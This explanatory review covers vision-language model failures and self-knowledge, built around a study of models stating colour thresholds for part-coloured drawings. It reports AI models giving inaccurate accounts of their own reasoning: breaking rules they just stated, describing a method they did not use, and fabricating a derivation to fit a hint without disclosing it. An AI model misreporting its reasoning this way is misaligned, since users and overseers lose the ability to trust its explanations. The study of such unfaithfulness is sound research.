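# Why vision-language models fail at reasoning, and how well they know their own limits

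## What a vision-language model is and what self-knowledge means for it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs and read documents and charts, and increasingly use them in fields such as medicine and law. Many VLMs write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or with the answer. A user can also ask a VLM how sure it is or what rule it uses to decide. Researchers disagree about why VLMs give wrong answers and how far to trust what the models say about themselves.

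Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) illustrate most of the dispute with an example in *When to Call an Apple Red*. They showed GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, a line drawing of an apple with part of its surface coloured red. The model wrote a rule that an object counts as red if at least 50% of its pixels are red. It then described the apple's pixels as "predominantly white" but answered "red", contradicting its own rule.

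### How an image becomes something a language model can read

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. To handle an image, it needs the image represented as vectors of the same length. Most current VLMs get these from a vision encoder, a separate network already trained on large numbers of images paired with text.

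*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives numbers for these steps in Google's Gemma 3. The encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring vectors then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 visual tokens. A final projection converts these to the width of the language model's input vectors. Each visual token represents roughly a square 56 pixels wide, so small details may be lost in the averaging.

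In Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors go into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the five models in the apple study, also attaches two-dimensional coordinates to its visual tokens, which preserves the picture's layout in the sequence, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes. The language model then predicts its reply one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write.

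Most language models use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the image comes before the question, the question cannot influence how the language model processes the visual tokens. The model can pick out what is relevant to the question only when it processes later tokens.

Some newer models have no encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that takes raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels. It replaces the 550-million-parameter encoder of the larger Gemma 4 models with a single matrix multiplication, which has 35 million parameters, so the language model itself must learn to extract shapes and colours.

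### Where a prior can enter

A world-knowledge prior is an expectation learned in training, such as "apples are red", that favours an answer before the model uses the image. The language model learns many such expectations from text alone, and training on images can add to them. The Qwen3-VL Technical Report (Qwen, 2025) describes a dataset of animals, plants, food and everyday objects, with captions that name each entity and describe its visual attributes. The sampling favours prominent entities. Qwen uses the dataset to improve recognition, but this kind of data presumably also strengthens the link between "strawberry" and "red", because most strawberries in photographs are red.

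The training objective can also let a model neglect the image. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* that their training loss applies only to text tokens, so visual tokens receive a learning signal only when text attends to them. In one of their encoder-free models, the share of attention going to visual tokens at the twelfth layer rose from 0.217 early in training to 0.645 once those tokens had become useful. Models with a pretrained encoder attended to the image from the start, but even they gain little from using it when they can complete a caption from its other words.

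When the model answers the question about the apple, the word "apple" and the visual tokens that identify the fruit both raise the probability of "red", while the visual tokens that encode the white surface lower it. In an ordinary photograph, the prior and the picture agree, so the answer doesn't reveal which one the model relied on. Researchers separate the two with counterfactual images that contradict the prior, such as a blue strawberry or a bird with three legs.

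### Four kinds of self-knowledge

"Self-knowledge" here means statements or signals from a model about its own behaviour that someone can check against that behaviour. The term implies nothing about whether the model has experience or awareness.

An introspective rule is a decision rule that a model or person claims to have used or says it will use, and the test is whether the decisions follow it. In the apple study, the rule is a threshold for coverage, the percentage of an object's colourable pixels that have the target colour. The stated threshold is the coverage at which the model or person says an object should be called that colour, and the empirical threshold is the coverage at which the answers actually switch. If a model knows its own rule, the two thresholds match.

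Confidence applies to a single answer. The model may state it in its reply, as a word or a percentage (verbalised confidence). A researcher may also compute it from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer (answer probability). The two can differ, since nothing makes the stated confidence match the token probabilities.

A forecast is a model's estimate of how well it will do on a whole kind of task. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) describe a kind of task to a model, show it two example questions, and ask what percentage of 100 new questions it would get right. GLM-4.6V-Flash, an open model, predicted 82% for visual mathematics and scored 52%. Even an accurate forecast would not by itself show self-knowledge, because a model could correctly predict a low score on a task that is hard for every model without any insight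 into its own weaknesses. Kim and Moon therefore separate this shared difficulty from weaknesses particular to one model.

Finally, a model may or may not recognise that the image lacks the evidence it needs, because the crucial part is blurred, outside the frame, or was never there. In that case the model should abstain, meaning decline to answer. Recognising missing evidence is different from having low confidence. A model can be unsure about a hard geometry problem even though the diagram shows everything it needs, or very sure of a colour that it has supplied from memory. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev et al., 2026) cites a medical study in which VLMs rarely flagged artificially degraded images as poor, even when asked to, and went on to offer a diagnosis.

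### Three senses of faithfulness

Researchers use "faithful" for at least three relations, and Nemitz and colleagues complain that earlier work also conflates faithfulness with consistency. Their case study helps to distinguish these. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, the most rule-abiding of their five models, an apple with 10% red coverage and varied whether they asked for the rule or the colour first.

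| Order of the questions | Stated threshold | Answer | Does the answer obey the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and colour in one turn | 30% | red | no |
| Rule with the image in view, then colour | 30% | red | no |
| Colour first, then rule | 75% | white | yes |
| Rule before any image, then colour | 65% | white | yes |

Rule faithfulness means that an answer follows the rule the answerer stated. A person or model that states a threshold of 30% should answer "red" when coverage is 30% or more and "white" when it is less. Claude broke its rule twice. In the second row, it had estimated the red area at about 15–25%, so its answer broke the rule even by its own estimate.

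Visual faithfulness is how accurately the statements about an image in a model's reasoning describe that image. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) divides a chain of thought into perception steps, which make claims about the image, and reasoning steps, which only work with earlier claims, and judges faithfulness by the perception steps alone. By this standard, the last row of the table shows poor visual faithfulness because Claude estimated 30–40% red, at least three times the real share, even though it then applied its 65% rule correctly. In the second row, it correctly described the apple as "predominantly white" but still broke its rule.

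Causal faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. In the third row, the answer obeys the rule, but the model wrote the rule afterwards, so the rule cannot have produced the answer. According to Uppaal and colleagues, written reasoning may not produce the answer even when it comes first. The model's internal features can lead straight to an answer, for instance through a language prior, while the chain of thought serves as a justification. Conversely, a model that ignored the threshold it had just stated and wrote "apples are red, so I will answer red" might be reporting the true cause of its answer.

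A model is consistent if its answers stay stable across conditions. Claude's threshold for the same apple varied between 30% and 75%, which is inconsistent however reasonable each reply was on its own. A model could also be consistent by stating 50% every time, yet never act on that threshold.

All of this is separate from accuracy. Uppaal and colleagues show that a model can reach a correct answer from invented visual details, or describe an image accurately and still answer wrongly. A model can also follow its own rule and be wrong. If its rule is "any red at all makes an object red", it is perfectly faithful to that rule when it calls a nearly white apple red. Nemitz and colleagues chose the task partly because there is no agreed correct answer for an apple that is half red.

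### Two meanings of "miscalibrated"

Nemitz and colleagues conclude that the introspective self-knowledge of VLMs is "miscalibrated", by which they mean that stated rules do not match actual behaviour. But in statistics and machine learning, calibration usually means agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. When a calibrated model gives answers 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right.

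In the appendix to the apple study, "calibration error" means the average distance between how often a model names the colour and an ideal step, which jumps from never to always at the model's stated threshold. It doesn't depend on the model's confidence or on whether its answers are correct, so a model could score a perfect zero and still be very overconfident about its answers to questions on charts. The rule experiment is therefore no evidence for or against trusting a VLM's confidence scores.

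### Looking inside the model

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to test what information they carry. It does not rely on what the model writes. Vo and colleagues, for example, use probes to predict, before a model starts writing its answer, whether it recognises what the picture shows. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

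Activation steering tests more directly whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers add a chosen direction to the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) derives such directions from two questions about the same counterfactual image. Answering "What color is this strawberry?" requires looking at the image, while answering "What color are most strawberries?" requires general knowledge. The difference between the activations for the two questions gives a direction that can push the answer towards what the image shows or towards the model's prior knowledge.

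### The rival explanations

One explanation of the failures is that the tasks are difficult. The encoder loses detail, the model misjudges an area or skips a step in a long argument, and harder tasks produce more such errors. If so, better perception and reasoning should prevent most failures. A second explanation is that the model's priors override evidence it has registered well enough. This explanation predicts errors even on very easy questions, whenever the picture contradicts what is usual. A third explanation concerns how the model describes itself. A rule, a confidence figure or a chain of thought is text that the model has learned to produce, and it need not control, or even reflect, the process that produces the answer.

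Nemitz and colleagues argue that models break their rules because of priors, not difficulty. But the explanations are compatible, and a single reply can illustrate all three. Claude overestimated the red area of its apple, gave the usual colour of apples as its answer, and disregarded its own threshold. The explanations may also interact, because priors have the most influence when visual evidence is weak, as it is when a task strains perception. The claim about self-description answers a somewhat different question from the other two, because a model can misreport how it reached a correct answer.

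A benchmark score does not show why a model got a question right or wrong. Vo and colleagues give two wrong answers that would each score zero. One model failed to identify what it saw. It placed Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, in Beijing, and a follow-up question showed that it had mistaken the building for the Forbidden City. In the other case, the model recognised a pale tussock moth but failed to produce a fact about it, its native region. A correct answer can also be reached in different ways. A model that calls an ordinary apple red scores the point whether or not it used the image, which is why Vo and colleagues replaced each picture with a white canvas and discarded every question that any of their four models could still answer.

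Vo and colleagues then diagnosed the remaining errors by changing one thing at a time. They tested whether a model could confirm the right name for the pictured entity and reject three wrong ones, and if it could, they repeated the original question with the name included. On questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, the models failed the recognition test in 9.2 to 22.7% of cases, depending on the model. In another 14.4 to 21.0%, they recognised the entity but answered correctly only once the question named it, and in about 37% they failed even then. Vo and colleagues call their labels for these failures operational, and warn that a model may pass the recognition test with too coarse a grasp of the entity to answer a question about it.

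## Does task difficulty explain wrong answers and unfaithful reasoning?

According to the difficulty explanation, VLMs answer wrongly when a task demands more than they can see or infer, and their written reasoning becomes less faithful as tasks get harder. Either claim could be true without the other, and researchers test them with different experiments. Both depend on what counts as a hard task.

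### Hard for whom?

A task can be hard for people, hard for all current models, or hard for one particular model. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 questions about photographs and video clips that most adults can answer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Twenty people got 93.1% right. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%, and most scored below 40%.

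GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote so that non-experts could not guess the answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models text versions of these questions, along with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 91.9% on MMLU and 88.9% on GPQA, a drop of only 3 points. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a much smaller model, fell from 79.5% to 49.2%. How much harder GPQA is than MMLU therefore depends on the model.

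These differences matter for the two claims. If nearly every model fails a question that people find easy, the cause may be a limitation the models share. But to test whether a model behaves differently when it struggles, an experimenter needs that model's own accuracy, because a benchmark's reputation for difficulty may not hold for that model.

### What the wrong answers get wrong

Guo and colleagues looked for the causes of failure in 8,573 wrong first attempts by 24 of their models. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, assigned each attempt one main cause from a list of eleven, grouped into three families.

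| Family | Share of failures | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: the answer misreads something the scene shows | 53% | wrong object, person or role (20%); wrong size, distance or fit (12%); wrong direction of facing (12%) |
| Latent inference: the answer misses or misreads something the scene only implies | 41% | missed the decisive cue (21%); misread motion or the order of events (8%) |
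| Reasoning: the facts are right but the conclusion is wrong | 5% | misjudged a line of sight (3%) |

On these figures, models usually fail because they don't take in the scene properly, and rarely because they reason badly from what they have taken in. But the choice of questions favours that result. Guo and colleagues excluded anything that required calculation or specialist knowledge, so the 5% is weak evidence about diagrams in a mathematics exam. They also rejected questions that a close-up of the right spot would answer, which removed the clearest tests of eyesight. The line between the first two families of error is also debatable. If "missed the decisive cue" counted as perception, perception's share would rise from 53% to about 75%.

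A bigger problem is that Claude Opus 5's listed inputs were the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the image. Its labels can record which fact an answer got wrong, but not why the model got it wrong. For example, one question was what would have to happen for a robot to move by itself. The robot is lying upside down with its wheels in the air, so someone would have to turn it over. GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, answered that the robot needed power and a program to turn its wheels. This could be a missed cue, but someone might say the same about robots in general, so a world-knowledge prior, which is not on the list of causes, would explain it equally well.

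Guo and colleagues tested whether models could answer from priors alone. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. Priors therefore rarely produce right answers on this benchmark, but they could still produce many of the wrong ones.

The models also tended to fail in the same way. On the 503 tasks that at least five models failed, Claude Opus 5 assigned the same cause to a median of 80% of the failing models. This suggests that the models found the same things difficult, but the method may exaggerate the agreement because Claude Opus 5 saw the same question and reference answer each time.

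Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Guo and colleagues ran models inside agent software that let them crop and zoom in on the material over many steps. Total failures on 387 tasks, across four pairings of model and software, fell from 944 to 759. Missed cues fell from 154 to 110, and errors about size or fit fell from 137 to 105. But the models mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in depth about as often as before (102 times before and 101 after). So the models could avoid some perception failures by looking again, but the depth errors look more like a real limit.

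The agents also reasoned much more, so the gain may not come from looking alone. Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3% in one of these set-ups, but it used about 44,000 reasoning tokens per task, compared with roughly 2,900 in the main test. More reasoning without the tools improved scores less consistently. On questions about what had happened before a picture was taken, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 64% to 50% when its reasoning effort went up one level, though there were only 50 questions.

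### Failures of recognition and failures of knowledge

Vo and colleagues identified the cause of a wrong answer by testing the model again, first on recognition and then with the entity named in the question. To study recognition failures caused by poor images, they took pictures that a model had recognised, gradually added blur, noise and compression and lowered the resolution, and kept the first version that the model no longer recognised. They matched the number of these cases to the number of unrecognised entities in clear pictures, so their data can't show how often poor images cause errors in practice.

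The four models did worse on questions about plant and animal species than on questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and the best model answered only 20.8% of the species questions correctly. The models failed the recognition test in 6.4 to 26.4% of cases. In 13.0 to 21.3%, they recognised the species but needed its name in the question to answer correctly. In 50.7 to 63.8%, they recognised the species but still answered incorrectly when the question named it.

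Most of these errors therefore seem to come from missing knowledge, whereas Guo and colleagues found that perception errors were the largest family. The two studies don't conflict, because Guo and colleagues excluded specialist knowledge, while the other study chose questions that require facts from outside the picture. Neither study shows how often VLMs make perception or knowledge errors in general.

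The cases where the model answers correctly once it is given the entity's name fit least well with the idea that a task is simply too hard. In these cases, the model can recognise the entity and can recall the fact, but fails when it has to do both from the picture. Vo and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found a possible reason: the model identifies the entity in layers that come too late for it to retrieve the associated facts. If so, the model can do each step but has difficulty combining them.

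Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict each result from the model's activations before it began its answer. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a probe finds more of the relevant cases with fewer false alarms. On a scale to 100, the best probe for whether a model that had recognised the entity would answer correctly scored 62.7, against 29.6 for random guessing. But the best probe for distinguishing facts the model lacked from facts it could produce once given the entity's name scored only 53.5, against 49.8 for guessing, so the activations they examined gave little indication of which of these two failures would occur.

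As a further check, they used the probes to choose a remedy for each question. Depending on the choice, GPT-5 repaired the image, identified the entity, rewrote the question or supplied a relevant fact, and the original model then tried again. Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points. In most settings, supplied facts produced the largest part of the gain, but they would probably help whatever the diagnosis. The rewritten questions are better evidence for the diagnosis because they contributed to the gain by stating only the name that the model itself had given.

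### What unfaithful reasoning looks like

Most of the evidence for the second claim, about faithfulness, comes from text-only language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that nobody should treat it as an explanation without further checks. They still recommend it for communication and monitoring.

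For them, reasoning is a faithful explanation only if it meets four criteria:

- **Causal relevance:** each step matters to the conclusion. If someone can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning and not from an unstated motive.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning discloses all the critical causes of the answer, though not every internal computation.
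- **Soundness:** the steps follow proper standards, such as logic. Barez and colleagues apply this less strictly, since a model may itself reason badly.

None of these criteria refers to difficulty, and the failures they describe occur on both easy and hard problems. Researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59, and found that it partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. But when asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying. On much harder problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, models sometimes wrote nonsensical simplifications and still reached the correct solution.

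Barez and colleagues also examined 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% relied on it as an account of how a model works. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the figures are approximate.

### Do models disclose less on harder questions?

To test whether a model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer, experimenters often add an influence themselves. Young asked each model a question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model switched to C, the hint had presumably influenced it, and Young checked whether the reasoning showed that the model had relied on the hint.

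Young's method follows an experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), who also used questions from MMLU and GPQA. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases in that experiment, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In Young's version, the 12 models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

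The measured disclosure rate also depends on the judge. In Young's 10,276 cases, it was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and 82.6% when a combination of keyword searches and three other models was used. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

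Comparing disclosure rates on MMLU and the harder GPQA could show whether disclosure falls with difficulty, but the overall rates pool the two sets. Young's results still allow an indirect comparison, since every model faced the same questions and the less accurate models must have found them harder. The six most accurate models disclosed the hint in 77.7% of cases on average, against 59.6% for the other six. This fits the claim that disclosure falls as questions get harder for a model. However, the models also differ in training, and the pattern has clear exceptions. For example, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think answered only 73.3% of the questions correctly without hints but disclosed the hint in 81.0% of cases.

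### Altering a step in the reasoning

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measure something else: how far the text of the reasoning constrains the answer. Their main experiment uses Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, and proceeds as follows:

1. The model answers a question with written reasoning. Jia and Mu keep only correct answers with at least three steps.
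2. They alter one step, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. On arithmetic problems, they might change a 2 to a 7. On multiple-choice questions, they might insert a confident statement that a wrong option is correct.
3. They delete everything after the altered step and make the model continue from there. If they asked for the answer in a new turn instead, the model could solve the problem afresh from the question.
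4. They classify the continuation. The model may silently bypass the error and reach the right answer, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer, which they call error propagation.

Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, did most of the classifying. The distinction between bypassing an error and correcting it proved unreliable. When Jia and Mu varied the instructions to the judge, the share of the continuations they reclassified that were labeled bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Error propagation did not vary in this way because it requires a wrong final answer, so Jia and Mu base their main claims on it.

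They used three sets of questions: GSM8K (school-level arithmetic), MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, difficult reasoning tasks). They then repeated the experiment with two other small models. Each cell below gives the model's ordinary accuracy, then the rate of error propagation.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 86.5% / 3.9% | 74.8% / 22.3% | 57.9% / 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.3% / 12.4% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 40.1% / 65.5% |
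| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5% / 5.1% | 52.4% / 2.7% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

The altered reasoning had almost no effect on Gemma's answers to easy arithmetic problems but often determined its answers on BBH. Jia and Mu call reasoning "decorative" on easy tasks and "load-bearing" on hard ones. If faithfulness meant only that the text constrains the answer, reasoning would be more faithful on harder tasks.

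### Is it difficulty or the kind of error?

The comparison across question sets is weak because the original experiment made numerical alterations only to GSM8K and verbal ones to MMLU and BBH. The errors in GSM8K might have had little effect on Gemma because changed numbers are easy to ignore. Jia and Mu therefore added the missing combinations of question set and alteration type, using BBH's multistep arithmetic as the hard task.

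| Alteration | GSM8K (easy) | Multistep arithmetic (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Error propagation was higher on the hard task with either kind of alteration, so the kind of alteration can't account for the whole difference. Jia and Mu also fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8% of the variation it explained to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of alteration.

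The kind of alteration matters more than that result suggests. On multistep arithmetic, moving from verbal to numerical alterations raised error propagation by 45.9 percentage points. Moving from the easy task to the hard one with verbal alterations raised it by only 12.1 points. Jia and Mu explain that a false number damages the calculation in arithmetic tasks but is largely irrelevant to tasks about logic or counting. Difficulty seems to matter most when the rest of the reasoning has to use the error.

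Jia and Mu consider their cleanest evidence to be a comparison of 29 MMLU subjects, which all have four answer options and received the same kinds of alteration. Error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The size of a numerical error made little difference, as the rate within a task changed by no more than 4 points whether they added 1 to a number or more than doubled it.

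Human checks narrowed the gap between question sets. In a random sample, two annotators found error propagation in 24% of BBH cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. Many of the disputed cases were correct answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. The question sets stayed in the same order, with 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

### How far a model's own accuracy predicts the effect

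Jia and Mu conclude that reasoning constrains the answer more as a task approaches the limits of a model's competence. The Llama results support this, since Llama was less accurate than Gemma on every set and its answers followed more of the errors in the reasoning. The DeepSeek results support it better than Jia and Mu suggest, because the model's error propagation rises steadily as its accuracy falls. Jia and Mu treat its low error propagation on MMLU as a reversal of the expected order, but DeepSeek was more accurate on MMLU than on GSM8K, so MMLU was the easier set for it.

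Accuracy does not predict the rate of error propagation, though. On BBH, DeepSeek was right 20.2% of the time and followed only 16.8% of errors, while Gemma was right 57.9% of the time and followed 40.9%. Jia and Mu suggest that DeepSeek's training for reasoning taught it to check its own steps. They also kept only its longer chains of thought, which makes its rates hard to compare with the others. The task matters too. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 55.3%, close to Gemma's on BBH, but it followed only 12.4% of errors. The different kinds of alteration may explain part of that gap.

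Jia and Mu also trained a probe on Gemma's activations, which predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether the model would follow an error. But when they steered the activations along directions taken from such probes, they changed the behaviour in at most about a quarter of the cases in which Gemma followed an error.

None of the three models has more than 9 billion parameters, and all the tasks are text-only. In a VLM, an altered step might be a claim about the image, which the model could check by attending to the visual tokens again. Jia and Mu's results can't show whether a VLM would make that check.

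### Why both findings can be true

A finding that models disclose less on hard tasks would not contradict Jia and Mu. Their test measures how much the written reasoning affects the answer, while a hint test checks whether the reasoning includes something that influenced the answer. Reasoning can strongly affect an answer and still omit a hint that influenced it.

Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach that answer. If someone had changed the 0.8 and made the model continue, the answer might well have changed too. The answer would then seem to depend on the written reasoning, even though the model had invented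 the value to fit the hint.

Conversely, on an easy problem, a model may describe its method accurately but not need the description, so it reaches the right answer even after someone corrupts a step. Jia and Mu state that reasoning can be faithful in this sense even when the model often bypasses it.

The claim that reasoning gets less faithful as tasks get harder is therefore too broad. In small text models, the answer generally depends more on the reasoning when tasks are harder, and the evidence that harder tasks reduce disclosure is indirect. If this also holds for VLMs, a written rule should have the least influence on judgements that are easy for the model, which may include naming the colour of an apple.

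## Testing whether models follow a rule they have stated

Nemitz and colleagues test rule-following by asking models the colour of a simple drawing, which looks like a very easy question. They argue that models break their stated thresholds even on this question, so difficulty isn't the cause.

### The drawings

To build the Graded Color Attribution dataset, Nemitz and colleagues took 493 object names from an existing collection of counterfactual images and searched the web for a black-and-white outline drawing of each. They avoided photographs because shading and backgrounds could affect the colour judgement. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the candidates, the researchers removed more by hand, and 220 objects remained. They also generated 25 outlines of circles, triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons.

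Their software divided each image into small square patches and filled the patches in random order until it reached the target coverage. There are 13 levels: 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 55, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100%. The colour accumulates, so an apple at 30% keeps every red patch it had at 20%. There are three conditions:

- **Usual colour:** 199 of the objects, such as an ant, in a typical colour that GPT-4o chose after seeing the outline.
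- **Counterfactual colour:** 215 of the objects in an unusual colour, such as a blue strawberry.
- **Shapes:** the 25 outlines, each in nine colours. A pentagon has no usual colour, so these serve as a control.

Nemitz and colleagues report that the full dataset has about 19,000 images. The three conditions at 13 levels account for only 8,307 of them. Some of the rest may come from the software's option to colour the background instead of the object.

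The five models were GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

### Four ways of asking for the rule

Nemitz and colleagues used two prompts. One tells the model to reason step by step and derive a rule for determining the colour of an object in an image. The other is a question about the object's colour, such as "What color is the apple in the image?" They combined the prompts in the four ways already described for Claude Opus 4.6: both together, the rule before the colour with the image in view, the colour before the rule, and the rule before any image was shown.

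The stated threshold is the only standard of correctness. If the threshold is X and the coverage is Y, a faithful answer names the colour when Y ≥ X and says "white" when Y < X.

On the apple that was 10% red, Claude Opus 4.6 broke its rule twice and followed it twice, but the two answers this criterion counts as faithful are not equally good evidence of rule-following. In one case, the model answered "white" first, then estimated the red area at 10–15%, and then gave a threshold of 75%, which it called an "industry standard". Any threshold above 10% would have fitted, so this order of questions tests whether a model can write a rule to match an answer, which is easier than following one. In the other case, it stated its rule before seeing the image and then applied it, but it badly overestimated the red area. With a threshold of 30% instead of 65%, the same overestimate would have led it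 to say "red", and the criterion would have counted a misjudged area as a broken rule.

### When models start to name the colour

At 0% coverage the drawing is plain black and white. Claude Opus 4.6 never named a colour for these drawings, but GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B did in 15 to 25% of cases. These three models did not do this with shapes, so they seem to have supplied the object's usual colour from memory.

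At 10% coverage, the same three models already named the colour for most objects. Claude Opus 4.6 did so only at higher coverage, but between 20 and 40% it named the colour more often than people did. Above 55%, all the models named the colour almost every time.

The answers at 0% coverage are hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. A model with any threshold above zero breaks its rule if it names a colour at 0%, so the faithfulness of these three models should be about 75 to 85% there. But Nemitz and colleagues report faithfulness rates near 100% at that level for all models in all three conditions.

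### Thresholds that drift with the image

The models also changed their rules to suit the picture. For objects in their usual colour, Qwen3.5-9B's average threshold rose from 30% when the drawing had no colour to over 60% when it was fully coloured. Nemitz and colleagues measured this drift by fitting a straight line to the stated thresholds. A slope of 0.5 means that 10 more points of coverage raise the threshold by 5 points. These are the slopes for objects in their usual colour:

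| Model | Both together | Image and rule, then colour | Colour, then rule | Rule before image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.011 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.208 | 0.148 | 0.160 | −0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.289 | 0.302 | 0.171 | −0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.538 | 0.288 | 0.188 | 0.000 |

In the last column, the model states the rule without seeing an image, so slopes near zero are expected. They confirm that the drift in the other columns comes from the image. Nemitz and colleagues infer that models make up a rule in response to the picture instead of retrieving a stable one. A more charitable reading is that a model shown an apple takes the prompt as a request for a rule that suits that apple. On either reading, a user who learns the model's threshold from one image can't rely on it for the next.

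Drift probably also makes models look more faithful than they are. When coverage is low, models also state a lower threshold, so a colour answer is less likely to break the rule. This may partly explain why faithfulness was lowest when models stated the rule before seeing the image. But drift and rule-breaking don't always go together, since GPT-5-mini often broke its rule even though its thresholds barely moved.

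### How often models break their rules

Nemitz and colleagues say in their abstract that GPT-5-mini violates its stated rules in "nearly 60%" of cases on objects with strong colour priors. This appears to be the rate at the worst coverage levels, where they report that the model's faithfulness drops "as low as 40%", which corresponds to 60% violations. Faithfulness is close to 100% at both ends of the scale, so the average must be well above 40%. In their discussion, they also say that GPT-5-mini's faithfulness falls below 20%, which matches neither figure.

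The "calibration error" described earlier gives a better idea of the average. Since every colour answer below the stated threshold is a violation, and so is every "white" above it, the error is in effect the violation rate, although the averaging may not weight every image equally. These are the errors in per cent, rounded to one decimal place:

| Model | Usual colour | Counterfactual colour | Shapes |
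|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.2 | 31.1 | 23.4 |

GPT-5-mini broke its rule in roughly a quarter of cases with the usual colour and an eighth of cases with shapes. These averages depend on the mix of images, because at 0% and 100% coverage almost any threshold gives the same answer. A model that followed no rule could still score well on those images. A test with more images in the middle of the range would show more violations.

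### How much of the error comes from priors?

All five models had their highest error on objects in their usual colour and their lowest on shapes. The prompts were the same for both, so something about the drawings must explain the difference. Priors are one possible explanation, but the drawings also differ in their lines. Before colouring, outlines and other marks took up about 34% of the pixels in an object and 14% in a shape. Denser lines leave less white, which could encourage a colour answer. But lines can't be the whole explanation. They take up about a third of the pixels in objects in both usual and counterfactual colours, yet all five models had a higher error on those in their usual colour. This gap ranges from less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 to nearly 8 for GPT-5-mini.

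The lines also make "percentage of pixels" ambiguous, because coverage counts only the pixels that the software could colour. If a third of an object's pixels are lines, then at 50% coverage only about a third of all its pixels are red. For a model that included the lines in the total, a 50% rule would not be met until coverage reached about 75%, so it would answer "white" too often. The models instead named the colour too early.

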